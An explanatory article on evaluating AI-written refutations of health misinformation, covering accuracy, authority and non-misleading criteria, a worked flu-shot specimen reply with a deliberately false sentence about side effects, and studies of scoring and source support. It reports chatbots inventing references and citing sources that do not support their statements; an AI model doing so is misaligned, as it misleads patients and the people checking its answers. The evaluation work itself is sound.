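# Judging AI-written refutations of false health claims: accuracy, authority and not misleading the reader

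## What is a refutation, and what do the three criteria check?

People now often ask a chatbot the health questions they once typed into a search engine. The chatbot uses a language model, a program that has learned from vast amounts of text how to write replies. If a user asks whether a vaccine causes infertility, the chatbot will usually explain in a few sentences that the vaccine does not. Researchers are also building systems that write such replies to social media posts without being asked.

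Judging the replies takes more than checking their facts. A reply can reach the right conclusion through an argument that doesn't support it, cite a respected body on a point nobody raised, or leave its reader with a false belief even though every sentence in it is true.

### What a refutation contains

A refutation is a reply that identifies a claim, says it is false and explains why. *A Scoping Review of Natural Language Processing in Addressing Medically Inaccurate Information* (Sun, Yim and colleagues, 2025) lists correcting misinformation as a separate task from detecting it, and includes evaluation standards among the remaining problems.

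A chatbot can fail to identify the claim, giving good general advice that never addresses the false belief in the question. *MedRedFlag* (2026), a test built on patients' questions that contain false assumptions, checks for this. A second language model reads each reply and scores every assumption 1 if the reply directly addresses or corrects it and 0 if it does not, copying out the sentences that earned the 1. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, Reis, Bayer and colleagues (2026), all employees of the vaccine maker Pfizer, had two medical experts answer yes or no to whether the reply "explicitly addressed and refuted" the myth. *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Evidence-Based Counterspeech Against Health Misinformation* (2025) uses a cruder check, measuring relevance with BM25, a search-engine score based on shared words.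 A reply that endorsed the claim could share as many words with it as one that denied it.

A verdict on a claim need not be just true or false. In the fact-checking system of *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026), a language model reads the claim alongside a set of passages and picks one of four verdicts: supported, refuted, not enough information, or conflicting evidence. A simple program then keeps "refuted" only if the model marked at least one passage as contradicting the claim, with a confidence of 0.6 or more; otherwise it changes the verdict to "not enough information". Not all human fact-checkers like one-word verdicts. *Show Me the Work* (2025), a study of what fact-checkers want from automated tools, notes that organisations such as Full Fact and Pagella Politica publish verdicts of a sentence or more. A Polish fact-checker in the study wanted readers to remember the sentence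 rather than the label. If a health claim is partly true, a sentence can also say which part is right.

A refutation must also give reasons for its verdict. According to *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking* (2021), a justification must explain how the evidence bears on the claim, not just present it, and must also state any assumptions or common knowledge it uses and show the steps to the verdict. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (2022) separates two ways of refuting a claim. A fact-checker can produce evidence that makes the claim impossible, such as an official statistic that contradicts it, or show that whatever the claimant relied on does not support the claim. Fact-checkers took the second approach to the rumour that COVID-19 vaccines may kill sharks, which did not require proof that sharks would be unharmed, and they had none. Strictly,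 this approach shows only that a claim is baseless, not that it is false, so a careful writer would word the verdict to match.

### Thirteen "refutations" that refute nothing

Malek, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Intervention in Health Misinformation Using Large Language Models for Automated Detection*, built a system to detect COVID-19 misinformation and answer it. A classifier first decides whether a post is misinformation. ChatGPT then assigns the post to one of 13 themes, such as home remedies, testing or lockdowns, and the system returns the one text that the researchers prepared for that theme. They call these texts refutations. The vaccine refutation begins "This content may contain misinformation related to COVID-19 vaccines" and then mentions false claims about safety, efficacy and side effects. The other twelve are nearly the same with the topic changed, though the third also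 mentions conspiracy theories and the thirteenth is a catch-all for posts that don't fit the other themes.

One of their examples is a post about a video in which Bill Gates supposedly admits that the vaccine will kill 700,000 people. The system files it under conspiracy theories, and the matching text states that the post may contain conspiracy theories and distorted facts. The reader never learns whether Gates said this, or what he did say. The text is a warning label rather than a refutation, because it names a topic instead of the claim, hedges the verdict with "may", and gives no reasons.

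Malek and colleagues had practical reasons for responding to themes rather than individual claims. Training a system to answer each claim individually requires a large collection of false posts paired with good answers, which is hard to put together. False claims also keep changing their wording, which causes problems for systems tied to particular claims, whereas a text about a whole theme still applies when a claim is paraphrased. But a text that fits every vaccine rumour cannot contain the fact that answers any one of them. The researchers report that the classifier sorted 98% of its test items correctly and that ChatGPT matched 82% of 130 documents to the right theme. They report no accuracy score for the thirteen texts, and it is hard to see how one could be defined, since a statement that a post *may* contain misinformation is almost impossible to get wrong.

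### A specimen reply

A reply can have all the parts of a refutation and still be a poor one. Take the claim that the flu shot gives you the flu, and suppose a chatbot answers it like this:

1. This is false.
2. The injected vaccine contains no live flu virus.
3. The CDC says the vaccine is safe.
4. Millions are vaccinated each year, so it cannot cause flu.
5. There is no evidence of side effects.
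6. The vaccine can halve your risk of flu.

The verdict and sentence 2 are both right. Injected flu vaccines contain either killed virus or just proteins from it, and neither can infect anybody. (The nasal-spray vaccine contains weakened live virus, so the word "injected" matters.) Sentence 2 is also the best kind of reason available here, because it shows that the claim can't be true.

The sentences after that are weaker. Sentence 3 cites the CDC, the main US public-health agency, on the shot's general safety, but the question was about catching flu. The reasoning in sentence 4 is bad, since millions of people also smoke each year and smoking still causes cancer. Sentence 5 is false, because sore arms, aches and mild fevers are common after the shot, and serious allergic reactions do happen, though rarely. Sentence 6 may mislead readers, because protection varies a lot between seasons and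 halving a small risk is a small benefit.

Sentence 5 probably does the most harm. Feeling achy and feverish the day after the shot is an obvious reason to believe it gave you flu. A good reply would explain that those symptoms are the immune system reacting to the vaccine. This one denies that the symptoms exist, even though the reader may well have had them.

### The criteria

Accuracy requires the verdict and every factual statement in the reply to be correct. The specimen fails this criterion because sentence 5 is wrong, even though the verdict is right.

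Authority depends on whether the reply relies on scientific evidence and on sources that deserve trust *on the point at issue*. That qualification is needed for cases like sentence 3, because a source can be excellent in general but irrelevant to the claim in question.

A reply is non-misleading if a typical reader would draw true conclusions from it, including from what it implies or leaves out. Fact-checking each sentence separately cannot establish this, because the criterion concerns what the reader ends up believing.

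Sound reasoning, meaning reasons that are true and that support the conclusion, works better as a separate criterion alongside the other three than as part of authority, because a reply can cite good evidence and still reason badly from it. In sentence 4, for example, the premise that millions of people get the vaccine is true, and so is the conclusion, but the premise doesn't support the conclusion. Citing official vaccination figures would not fix that. Sound reasoning also differs from the standard in *A Survey on Automated Fact-Checking*, which describes a good justification as a readable and plausible account of how the model reached its verdict, whether or not the verdict is correct. An honest account of a bad argument could meet that standard.

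No published rubric appears to use accuracy, authority and non-misleading together. Studies choose their own criteria and often define the same term differently. In *Comparing the Accuracy of Two Generated Large Language Models*, Luo, Miao and colleagues (2024) apply "accuracy" only to the verdict and use a separate measure, "effectiveness", for whether the explanation is correct. In one case, GPT-4 gave a correct explanation but the wrong verdict. Given the true statement that people who drink milk regularly can still be short of vitamin D, it explained that milk alone might not supply enough, but classed the statement as a rumour.

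In *Evaluating the reliability and information quality of ChatGPT responses on vaccine hesitancy*, Güvercin, Koçak and Aytekin (2026) define scientific accuracy as agreement with current evidence and accepted medical literature, and their experts give the whole response a single mark for it from 1 to 10. They have five other criteria, including the correction of misinformation and source attribution, but none for misleading the reader. They define source attribution as whether the response refers to reliable sources or organisations to support its information, and sentence 3 of the specimen could well earn credit for that.

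In the *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Framework*, factual accuracy means that a language model has compared the reply with the evidence the system gathered, so an error in that evidence can go undetected. *Ask or Answer* (2026) instead covers nearly everything with one label. Its judge, also a language model, must mark a reply 0 for factual error if it contains any false, misleading or unsupported health claim. The specimen would get a 0, but the label alone would not show whether sentence 5 or sentence 6 was the reason. Two studies can therefore both report that a chatbot was "90% accurate" after measuring quite different things.

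### What the website checklists took for granted

Many of these criteria come from checklists for judging health websites, most of which predate chatbots by decades. Güvercin and colleagues compiled their six criteria from such tools, including the four that follow.

The HONcode is a code of conduct for health sites, and the version in Health On the Net's *The HONcode in brief* dates from 1997. The first of its eight principles, "Authoritative", requires that advice come from "medically trained and qualified professionals" unless the site clearly states otherwise. The JAMA benchmarks, named after the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, also date from 1997. According to *A Dose of Clarity*, a page scores one point each for identifying its authors, giving its references, disclosing ownership and conflicts of interest, and showing its dates.

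*Evaluating Information* (2010), from Meriam Library at California State University, Chico, sets out the CRAAP test for students. The name stands for currency, relevance, authority, accuracy and purpose, so the test shares two of the three criteria, accuracy and authority. To judge authority, students are supposed to ask about the author's credentials, employer and contact details, and whether the web address ends in something like .gov or .edu.

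DISCERN is a questionnaire for judging written information about treatments, designed for people without specialist knowledge. Its designers acknowledge that it therefore cannot assess the scientific quality or accuracy of the evidence behind a publication, so a text can score well and still be wrong. But two of the qualities on its list, balance and reference to areas of uncertainty, are early versions of the requirement not to mislead. Shah, Surian and colleagues (2019), in *Automatically applying a credibility appraisal tool to track vaccine-related communications*, took that requirement further in a seven-point checklist for web pages about vaccines, adapted partly from DISCERN. One point is that the page must not exaggerate or misrepresent the available evidence. They wanted more than a true-or-false test because, they observed, a communication can be true but misleading, and they gave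 false balance in the news as an example.

Much of this assumes that a text has a named author with qualifications, an employer and perhaps a reputation to lose. Readers who cannot check the medical claims themselves can check the author instead, which was a sensible shortcut for websites. A chatbot's reply has no such author, but researchers still apply the checklists to it. *Assessing Quality, Readability, and Transparency of Online and AI-Generated Information* (Srinivasan, Baskaran and colleagues, 2026) compared 75 websites about type 2 diabetes with leaflets from four chatbots. The two groups scored about the same on DISCERN, with 42.6 for the websites and 43.9 for the leaflets out of a possible 80. On the JAMA benchmarks, the websites averaged 2.74 out of 4, and every leaflet scored 0.

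Four leaflets is a tiny sample, but *Evaluation of ChatGPT-4 as an Online Outpatient Assistant in Puerperal Mastitis Management* also reports a score of zero. It attributes the score to an inherent limitation of ChatGPT, whose answers carried no authors, dates or disclosures. A zero does not show that the medical content is bad. *Benchmarking public large language model responses to patient-facing varicose veins questions* warns that the JAMA items may not fit chatbot replies well, and that neither they nor DISCERN establish whether individual claims are correct. A user could also raise the score by asking the chatbot to add a byline and a date, without changing any of the medical statements.

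Some other clues on the checklists no longer work, for a different reason. Under accuracy, Meriam Library has students look for spelling and grammar mistakes and for emotional language. If a person wrote the page, careless spelling is some evidence of careless research. But a language model spells well and keeps an even tone whether its facts are right or wrong, so it could write "There is no evidence of side effects" just as calmly and correctly if there were such evidence.

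The checklists' requirements about sources carry over to chatbots. Health On the Net also required sites to give clear references to source data and to back any claim about a treatment's benefits with balanced evidence, and a reader can hold a chatbot to both. The authority of a model's reply therefore has to be judged by the evidence and sources it relies on, not by who or what wrote it. Güvercin and colleagues point out that chatbots sometimes cite articles that do not exist, so the checker has to open each reference as well as note that it is there.

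## When is a refutation accurate?

Researchers use "accuracy" for three measurements. Two of them, verdict accuracy and statement accuracy, make up the accuracy criterion already defined. The third, faithfulness, is whether the reply agrees with the documents the model received, which may be wrong.

The specimen reply reaches the correct verdict but makes inaccurate statements, whereas GPT-4's reply about milk and vitamin D made accurate statements but reached the wrong verdict. A reply can also be faithful to its source without being accurate. Suppose a chatbot receives a leaflet that wrongly lists live virus among the ingredients of the injected flu vaccine. If the chatbot repeats this, its reply is faithful to the leaflet but false. If it ignores the leaflet and correctly writes that the injected vaccine contains no live virus, its reply is unfaithful.

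Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, tested how far models will follow bad documents. They took 203 questions that compare a treatment with an alternative, and reports of the randomised trials that answer them. They then replaced the treatment throughout with a made-up word, an unrelated medicine, an everyday object or a poison, and changed nothing else, so a model might read that patients did well on heroin. Nine models had to say whether the treatment raised the outcome, lowered it or made no difference, or answer "uncertain".

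Without the trial reports, the models were more likely to choose "uncertain" for the fake treatments than for the real ones. With the reports, they answered much the same for both. Even when the instructions encouraged scepticism, swapping in a fake treatment raised each model's share of "uncertain" answers by less than 13 percentage points on average. One model, reading about a trial of SIM cards, suggested that the term might mean some flat, possibly absorbable material. Mo and colleagues accept that people usually want a model to stick to the documents they give it. But these answers would score well on a test that measured only faithfulness to the documents.

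### Scoring statement by statement

The usual way to measure statement accuracy comes from FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023 and used on biographies written by language models. Huang, DeLucia and colleagues (2025), in *MedScore*, adapted it to medical answers. The method has three steps:

1. A language model splits the reply into single claims.
2. A language model checks each claim against a source, which for the biographies was Wikipedia.
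3. The score is the number of claims that pass, divided by the total.

If each sentence of the specimen counts as one claim, five of the six are true and the score is 83%. Sentence 4 passes despite its bad reasoning because the method doesn't check whether the conclusion after "so" follows. Sentence 3 also passes, since the CDC does say the vaccine is safe.

The score also depends on how the model splits the text. Sentence 4 makes two claims, and counting them separately gives six out of seven, or 86%. Sentence 1 means nothing on its own, so the model has to rewrite it as "It is false that the flu shot gives you the flu", which is nearly the same claim as the second half of sentence 4. Splitting can also make a true sentence false. If the model shortens sentence 2 to "The vaccine contains no live flu virus", the claim is no longer true of the nasal spray.

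Huang and colleagues found many errors of this kind when they used FActScore's original instructions on medical text. For example, the model extracted the claim "The tests are rare" from a sentence beginning "If the tests are rare or uncommon". They checked the claims from three replies by hand and judged 19% of those extracted with FActScore's instructions to be usable, compared with 72% of those extracted with their own.

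They also scored 300 replies in several ways. Doctors had written the original answers on Reddit, and a language model had reworded them after being told not to change the medical advice, so most of the content was presumably sound. The average score ranged from 32% to 95%, depending on how they split the replies into claims and what they checked the claims against. When they used their own splitting instructions, the average was 95% if a medical language model judged the claims from memory and 63% if the checker had to find support in a library of medical texts. The second figure was lower partly because the search often missed the relevant passage, and the checker then marked a true claim as false. A statement-level score therefore means little unless the researchers also report how they split the replies and what they checked the claims against.

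*VeriFact* (2025), a system that checks AI-written clinical notes against a patient's records, partly solves the problem of missing passages. Its judge can mark a claim "supported", "not supported" or "not addressed", so a gap in the records need not count as an error. Refutations are often short, and the original version of FActScore lowers the score of any text that yields fewer than ten claims. The specimen would lose marks for that alone. Huang and colleagues removed the penalty. They also acknowledge that the method cannot detect anything the reply leaves out.

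### When one false sentence matters most

Sentence 5, "There is no evidence of side effects", is by far the riskiest in the specimen, because a reader who believes it might not recognise a serious allergic reaction. The score of 83% doesn't reflect that risk and makes the specimen look mostly fine.

Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VetScore*, deal with this by weighting each claim. They work on answers to vets' questions, but the arithmetic would suit any medical text. A language model rates every claim from 1, for "no clinical consequence", to 5, for "direct patient harm". The rating reflects how much harm would follow if the claim were wrong and somebody acted on it, whether or not it is in fact wrong. The score is then

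score = (sum of w^2.426 over the claims that pass) ÷ (sum of w^2.426 over all claims)

where w is the harm rating. The researchers chose the exponent so that, if all five ratings were equally common, the claims rated 5 would carry half of the total weight. A claim passes in their system if the cited excerpts support it, which makes theirs a faithfulness score. Here is the same calculation for the specimen, with truth as the test and one plausible set of ratings.

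| Sentence | True? | Harm rating | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. This is false. | Yes | 3 | 14.4 |
| 2. The injected vaccine contains no live flu virus. | Yes | 3 | 14.4 |
| 3. The CDC says the vaccine is safe. | Yes | 2 | 5.4 |
| 4. Millions are vaccinated each year, so it cannot cause flu. | Yes | 3 | 14.4 |
| 5. There is no evidence of side effects. | No | 5 | 49.6 |
| 6. The vaccine can halve your risk of flu. | Yes | 2 | 5.4 |

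The true sentences carry about 54 of the 103.5 points, so weighting lowers the score from 83% to 52%. It also makes padding less useful. Six more true but trivial sentences would raise the unweighted score to 92%, but the weighted score only to 55%.

However, the score depends heavily on the ratings. If the rater had given sentence 5 a rating of 4 instead of 5, the score would be 65%. The scale is also partly arbitrary. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a safety test for medical advice, counts one severe harm as much as 24 mild ones and one moderate harm as much as eight. The researchers chose those multipliers because they kept the ranking of models stable. That is a sensible technical reason, but it isn't evidence that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one. Kartáč and colleagues also suggest using the ratings to flag any high-risk claim that lacks support. For a refutation, this is probably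 more useful than the average because an editor can see which sentence to fix.

### Checking a reply against the evidence it came from

The factual accuracy score in *Multi-Agent Retrieval-Augmented Framework for Evidence-Based Counterspeech Against Health Misinformation* actually measures faithfulness. Anik, Song and colleagues built the system to answer Reddit posts that contain false claims about COVID-19, flu and HIV. One component searches a fixed collection of material from the US National Institutes of Health and the World Health Organization. Another enters the post into the search engine DuckDuckGo and takes key sentences from the pages it finds, so the system can respond to recent events. The system keeps the ten best pieces of evidence and summarises them. A small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, writes a reply from the summary, and a final step makes it clearer and more polite in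 under 120 words.

An LLM judge, meaning a language model that scores another model's text, then compares the reply with the gathered evidence. The full system scored 0.86 out of 1 for factual accuracy. Without evidence, the same small model scored 0.81 with a bare request for a reply and 0.83 with more detailed instructions. Adding only the fixed collection to those instructions gave 0.81, and adding only the web search gave 0.83. The full system's advantage is small compared with the variation between individual replies, whose scores had standard deviations of about 0.2. On a separate set of tweets about COVID-19 vaccines, the full system scored 0.96, against 0.94 for the model with detailed instructions and no evidence.

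The scoring guidelines run from 1 to 5, but Anik and colleagues do not explain how they converted those marks into scores out of 1. A reply gets a 5 if it is entirely factual and confirmed by reliable sources, a 3 if it is mostly correct but "lacks sufficient evidence", and a 2 if it has some correct facts but also misleading information. The scale therefore measures both accuracy and supporting evidence, so a short reply could be entirely true and still get a 3.

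To check the judge, three people rated 100 replies on the same scale. Their scores varied at first, so they discussed the replies until they agreed on a final score for each. The judge's scores agreed with these final scores with a kappa of at least 0.69. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 0 for none and 1 for perfect agreement, and people usually call 0.69 substantial. The human raters also had instructions to compare each reply with the evidence provided and to check any links in it, so their agreement with the judge suggests that it compares texts much as people do, but cannot show that the evidence was right.

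If the web search finds a page claiming that flu shots have no side effects, the system may write sentence 5 of the specimen, and the judge will find that the sentence matches the evidence. A better reply that mentioned sore arms and mild fevers could lose marks for contradicting that evidence. The system filters out web results that seem inaccurate, and the summary is supposed to resolve conflicts between sources. But if it resolves one wrongly, a judge working from the summary will never see the other side. The obvious remedy is to check at least a sample of replies against something the system did not use, such as a systematic review or an expert who looks up the facts independently.

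### Partly true and unsettled claims

Some claims are partly true, and a single verdict hides which part. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (Abdaljalil and Serpedin, 2026) describes a program that breaks a scientific claim into the conditions that must hold for it to be true, then checks each one against the evidence. For example, an accurate reply to the claim "The flu shot made me ill because it gave me flu" would say that the claim as a whole is false because the shot did not give the person flu, but that it may well have made them feel ill.

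The instructions in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (2026) similarly allow the model to return "supports" only if it has evidence for the whole claim. If good evidence both supports and contradicts the claim and nothing resolves the conflict, the model must return "conflicting evidence" and cite both sides.

Other claims are unsettled because the studies are few or weak. Polzak, Lozano and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Match the Conclusions of Systematic Reviews?*, took their questions from Cochrane, an organisation whose systematic reviews gather and weigh the research on a medical question. They separate three findings that a careless reply might lump together as "there is no evidence that it works":

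- **No difference:** the studies compared the treatment with an alternative and found that the results were the same.
- **Uncertain effect:** the reviewers analysed the studies but could not reach a firm conclusion.
- **Insufficient data:** no study looked at the question, or none had enough data to analyse.

The claim that a remedy works better than a placebo can be called "false" only if research has found no difference or found harm. In the other two cases, the accurate verdict is "unproven". The verdict also depends on the claim's wording. "Scientists have proved that this remedy works" is false if the studies are weak, even though nobody knows whether the remedy works.

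Cochrane reviewers use GRADE to rate the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. They grade the studies on each outcome as a group. Evidence from randomised trials normally starts at high, and evidence from studies that only observe people starts at low. Reviewers lower the grade if the studies have serious flaws, have conflicting results, involve patients or treatments that differ from those in the question, or are too small to give a precise answer. They also lower it if they suspect that researchers left unfavourable results unpublished. They can raise the grade of observational evidence, for example if the effect is very large.

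The certainty grade describes how sure the reviewers are of a result, not how well a treatment works. A Cochrane review that Polzak and colleagues used found that two doses of the cholera vaccine Shanchol cut cases by 37% at one year and 64% at two years. The reviewers had high certainty in the 37% figure and moderate certainty in the 64% figure.

A refutation can match its wording to the GRADE rating of the evidence. If high-certainty evidence shows that a remedy does nothing, "this is false" is fair. With moderate certainty, "this is probably false" is more accurate, and with very low certainty, the accurate answer is that nobody knows. Too much caution is also an error. A reply that says the injected flu vaccine "probably" doesn't cause flu wrongly implies that the question is unsettled. The answer follows from what is in the vaccine and doesn't depend on a GRADE rating.

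A claim backed by strong evidence can still turn out to be false. Tayebi Arasteh (2026), in *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, took examples of such claims from a catalogue of 395 medical practices that had been standard until a randomised trial overturned them. He then asked 22 openly available models to grade the evidence behind clinical claims, and their answers were no better than chance. A simple statistical program that used the models' internal activity did better, though it seemed to rely mostly on the wording of the claims. If a chatbot built on one of these models cites "strong evidence" against a claim, the word "strong" gives the user almost no information about how good the evidence is.

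Adding a standard disclaimer does not fix this. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives only 2 points out of 5 to a reply that hedges with something like "please consult a doctor" but does not address the specific uncertainty. A reply gets 3 if it says what is uncertain and why. To get 4, it must also match its confidence to the evidence and separate what is established from what is not.

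### Why a verdict needs a date

A 2011 Cochrane review concluded that larger and better trials were needed to determine whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. A 2019 update concluded that the antibiotics may reduce the risk, though the benefit may be small and has to be weighed against the growth of resistant bacteria. A reply calling the claim that antibiotics prevent these infections "unproven" would therefore have been accurate in 2012 but out of date in 2020, while calling it "false" would have been wrong in both years.

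Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025) found that such changes are common in *Facts Fade Fast*. Of the 1,535 questions that Cochrane had reviewed more than once, 512 (a third) had a changed verdict. Most often the verdict went from "not enough information" to a definite answer, but some definite answers became uncertain again. Questions that reviewers return to are probably less settled than average, so the figure doesn't mean that a third of all medical verdicts will change. Official health advice changes too, sometimes for similar reasons.

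The researchers then put the 512 questions to eight models, without any documents, and asked them to choose between "supported", "refuted" and "not enough information". The models gave the outdated answer between 32% and 41% of the time, while random guessing among the three options would give it about 33% of the time. The models' explanations, which often referred to reviews that were many years old, are better evidence that the models had memorised old findings. The researchers also searched the training data of the one model whose data was fully public and found that it mentioned older reviews more often than newer ones, which is a plausible cause of the memorisation.

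Giving a model the latest guideline helps but doesn't fully solve the problem. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, tested 14 models on 1,709 revisions, giving them each old recommendation together with evidence from the guideline that revised it. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised the change in 98.0% of cases, gave a clinically correct answer in 91.6%, and included everything that had changed in only 77.9%. Language models did most of the scoring, and two clinicians checked a sample of 300 answers from a smaller model, Qwen3-4B.

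Zeng and colleagues found that that smaller model kept outdated content in 10.7% of cases where the guideline had changed how strong or certain a recommendation was, but in only 3.0% where the guideline had added something new. Changes in strength or certainty are the most likely to turn "false" into "unproven", or the reverse, and they may alter only a word or two of the text.

A refutation of a claim that is still under study should give the date of its evidence, as in "as of the 2019 review". The researchers scoring it should also date their reference standard. Otherwise, a model that draws on a newer review will lose marks for disagreeing with an outdated standard.

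### Do models say "not known" when they should?

Many medical benchmarks can't show whether a model admits doubt when it should, because every question has a definite answer and the model gains nothing by admitting doubt. *Knowing When to Abstain* (2026) criticizes existing benchmarks for this and introduces medical multiple-choice questions that test whether a model will decline to answer when important context is missing.

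The most relevant results for refutations come from Polzak and colleagues, who gave 24 models the studies behind 284 conclusions from 100 Cochrane reviews and asked them to reach their own conclusions. The five possible answers included "uncertain effect" and "insufficient data". The best model, DeepSeek V3, agreed with the reviewers 62% of the time. The models did best when a treatment clearly raised or lowered the outcome and worst when the right answer was "uncertain effect". In those cases, they tended to choose a more definite answer that looked plausible.

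The models also did worse as the GRADE certainty of the evidence fell. DeepSeek V3 matched the reviewers in 92% of cases where every individual study pointed to the reviewers' conclusion, but in only 41% where none did. When none did, the reviewers had often seen a reason to distrust the studies, and the model seems to have accepted the studies' findings uncritically. Instructing the models to consider each study's design and grade its evidence did not remove the problem. These models date from early 2025 or before, so newer ones may do better. However, *Twin Worlds* (2026) still describes reliable abstention as a challenge and cites findings that even large models often fail at it.

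Abdaljalil and Serpedin compared six models on two sets of scientific claims and questions. The models differed only modestly in raw accuracy, but letting them decline to answer helped a lot to control errors. The researchers conclude that judging when the evidence is sufficient matters more than finding the single best model. However, a chatbot that answered "not known" to everything would avoid stating falsehoods without ever refuting one. A fair test therefore has to include both settled and unsettled claims, and count "not known" as an error on settled ones, such as the claim that the flu shot gives you the flu.

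## What makes a cited source authoritative?

A chatbot can get every fact in a refutation right and still cite sources that a reader shouldn't rely on. Peng and Feng (2026), in *When fluency outpaces provenance*, suggest three questions about a citation: does the source exist, does it support the specific claim, and is it adequate for the reader's situation? The last question covers two separate faults, weak evidence and an unreliable publisher, so it helps to split it in two, making four checks.

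The table applies the checks to sentence 6 of the specimen reply, "The vaccine can halve your risk of flu". Each imaginary source fails only one check.

| Check | A source that fails it |
|---|---|
| The source exists | A large trial, with a plausible title and real researchers' names, that nobody ever ran |
| It supports the sentence | A large independent trial of the nasal-spray vaccine, when the reply is about the shot |
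| It is good evidence for that kind of question | A university clinic's note that, one winter, its vaccinated staff caught flu half as often as the others |
| Its publisher is competent and has no stake | The vaccine maker's own web page, which accurately reports a large randomised trial |

Nobody can run the other checks on a trial that doesn't exist, though the trial would pass them if it were real. The later checks are harder. A program can look up a title or compare a sentence with a page, but judging evidence takes some knowledge of research methods, and a publisher's financial interests may not appear on the page.

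### Sources that do not exist

Yao, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *AI misuse of retracted literature*, asked three chatbots to name the study behind each of 93 conclusions from stem-cell research. DeepSeek-V3 made up a reference in 82 answers, Grok 3 in 15 and ChatGPT-4o in 5. At first DeepSeek mostly invented titles, but later it added an author, a journal and a year.

Fake references are hard to spot by eye. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes an audit in which the fakes were on topic and correctly formatted, with plausible dates and the names of real researchers. Looking up a reference helps only if the checker compares the details, because a search can return a near match. When Yao and colleagues searched for some of the invented titles, they found the real paper that the chatbot should have named.

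Newer systems invent fewer references, so checking that a reference exists is now a weak test. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions, nearly all the references existed. The exception was GLM-5.1, which mostly made up clinical trial registration numbers. An LLM judge rated only 37.4% of the 4,649 real references as fully supporting the claim beside them, 46.7% as supporting part of it, and 15.9% as the wrong paper. A second judge put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%.

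### How researchers measure source support

Kevin Wu and colleagues at Stanford developed SourceCheckup to automate the second check. It works in four steps:

1. The program generates medical questions from the Mayo Clinic's pages for patients, a reference work for doctors called UpToDate, and a Reddit forum where people put questions to doctors.
2. The chatbot answers each question and gives its sources.
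3. The program splits the answer into single statements.
4. GPT-4 compares each statement with the sources and decides whether any of them supports it.

This gives two main scores: the share of statements that are supported and the share of answers in which every statement is supported. The second is much stricter because an answer fails if even one statement is unsupported.

Wu and colleagues reported early results in Stanford HAI's *Generating Medical Errors* (2024) and published the study in *Nature Communications* in 2025. They tested five models on 1,200 questions and checked more than 40,000 pairs of statements and sources. Even for the best system, GPT-4 with web search, about 30% of statements had no support in any source it gave, and nearly half of answers contained at least one such statement. Only 30% of its answers to questions from Reddit were fully supported. The four models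 without web search often gave web addresses that didn't work, and as few as 10% of Gemini Pro's answers were fully supported. In *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), Zhang, Chen and colleagues summarise the study's main finding as half or more of responses lacking full support.

Some of the errors are easy to miss. One answer recommended a starting dose of 360 joules for a monophasic defibrillator, which sends current in one direction. Its cited source discussed only biphasic defibrillators, which send current in both directions and use less of it. Another answer stated that the criteria for gambling addiction apply equally to everyone, but its cited source concluded the opposite.

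To test GPT-4 as a judge, doctors reviewed hundreds of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with the doctors' consensus more often than the doctors agreed with one another. This is a good result, but the comparison slightly favors GPT-4, because a consensus reduces the effect of individual doctors' mistakes and is easier to match than one doctor's opinion. SourceCheckup is also lenient because it passes a statement if any source in the answer supports it. A reader who opens the link beside the statement may still find nothing relevant.

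### Newer results from systems that search

In *Does the Citation Matter?*, Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) studied AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its ordinary search results. In September 2026 they collected 3,481 overviews for health questions. They then used HallOumi, a model built for comparing text with source documents, to check each statement against the pages cited for it. They left a statement out of the score if at least one cited page would not open and none of the pages that did open supported it.

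HallOumi classified 47.1% of the 12,175 statements it could score as supported, but it was too strict. When people checked 100 of its verdicts, they disagreed with 19, and in 16 of those they found support it had missed. After correcting for these errors, the researchers estimated that 56.7% of the statements had support (95% confidence interval: 45.3% to 68.6%). A further 20.8% of all the statements in the overviews were factual claims with no citation.

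These figures look worse than GPT-4's in 2024, but the questions, the judge and the rule for passing were all different, so they aren't evidence that search has got worse. Agnoli and colleagues mention another study of AI Overviews that found only 11% of claims unsupported, but it used simpler, non-medical questions and a general-purpose language model as the judge. As with statement accuracy, a percentage for source support is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured.

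Support is easier to check when the model quotes its source. Zhang and colleagues gave 14 models sections from four clinical guidelines and told them to back every claim with an exact quotation. A program can check whether the quoted words appear in the guideline, so the LLM judge only has to decide whether they prove the claim. The best models fully supported between 72% and 78% of their claims. Claude Opus 5 attached accurate quotations to 98.0% of its claims, but they fully supported only 37.1%. In most of the remaining cases, the quotation supported part of the claim. When the researchers searched the same sections for better quotations, Opus 5's figure rose to 85.1%, which means the guidelines usually did support its claims but it had quoted too little of them.

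A statement may be supported by its source but inaccurate, or accurate but unsupported. Agnoli and colleagues scored the overviews against marking schemes written by doctors and found no relationship between source support and the combined score for accuracy and completeness (a correlation of 0.01). Overviews without citations scored 40.4%, about the same as the 39.2% for those with citations. The researchers suggest that the model may answer mainly from what it learned in training, or write the answer first and then look for pages that match. Readers can still use a link to check a statement, but the statement may not have come from the linked page.

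Support scores also ignore sentences with no citation, so a chatbot could raise its score by citing only its safest statements. Sentence 2 of the specimen, on live virus, is correct and important but has no citation, so it would not affect the score. Researchers should also report how many factual statements have a citation. In the Google study, overviews on high-risk questions were the most likely to have no citations (17.6%, compared with 6.4% for low-risk questions).

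### Good evidence for which question?

The best source depends on what the reply is trying to establish. For the ingredients of the flu shot, the best source is the product information approved by a medicines regulator. For whether the shot prevents flu, it is a set of randomised trials, preferably in a systematic review. A side effect that affects one person in a million is unlikely to show up in a trial of even 30,000 people, so the best evidence for rare side effects comes from monitoring very large numbers of vaccinated people.

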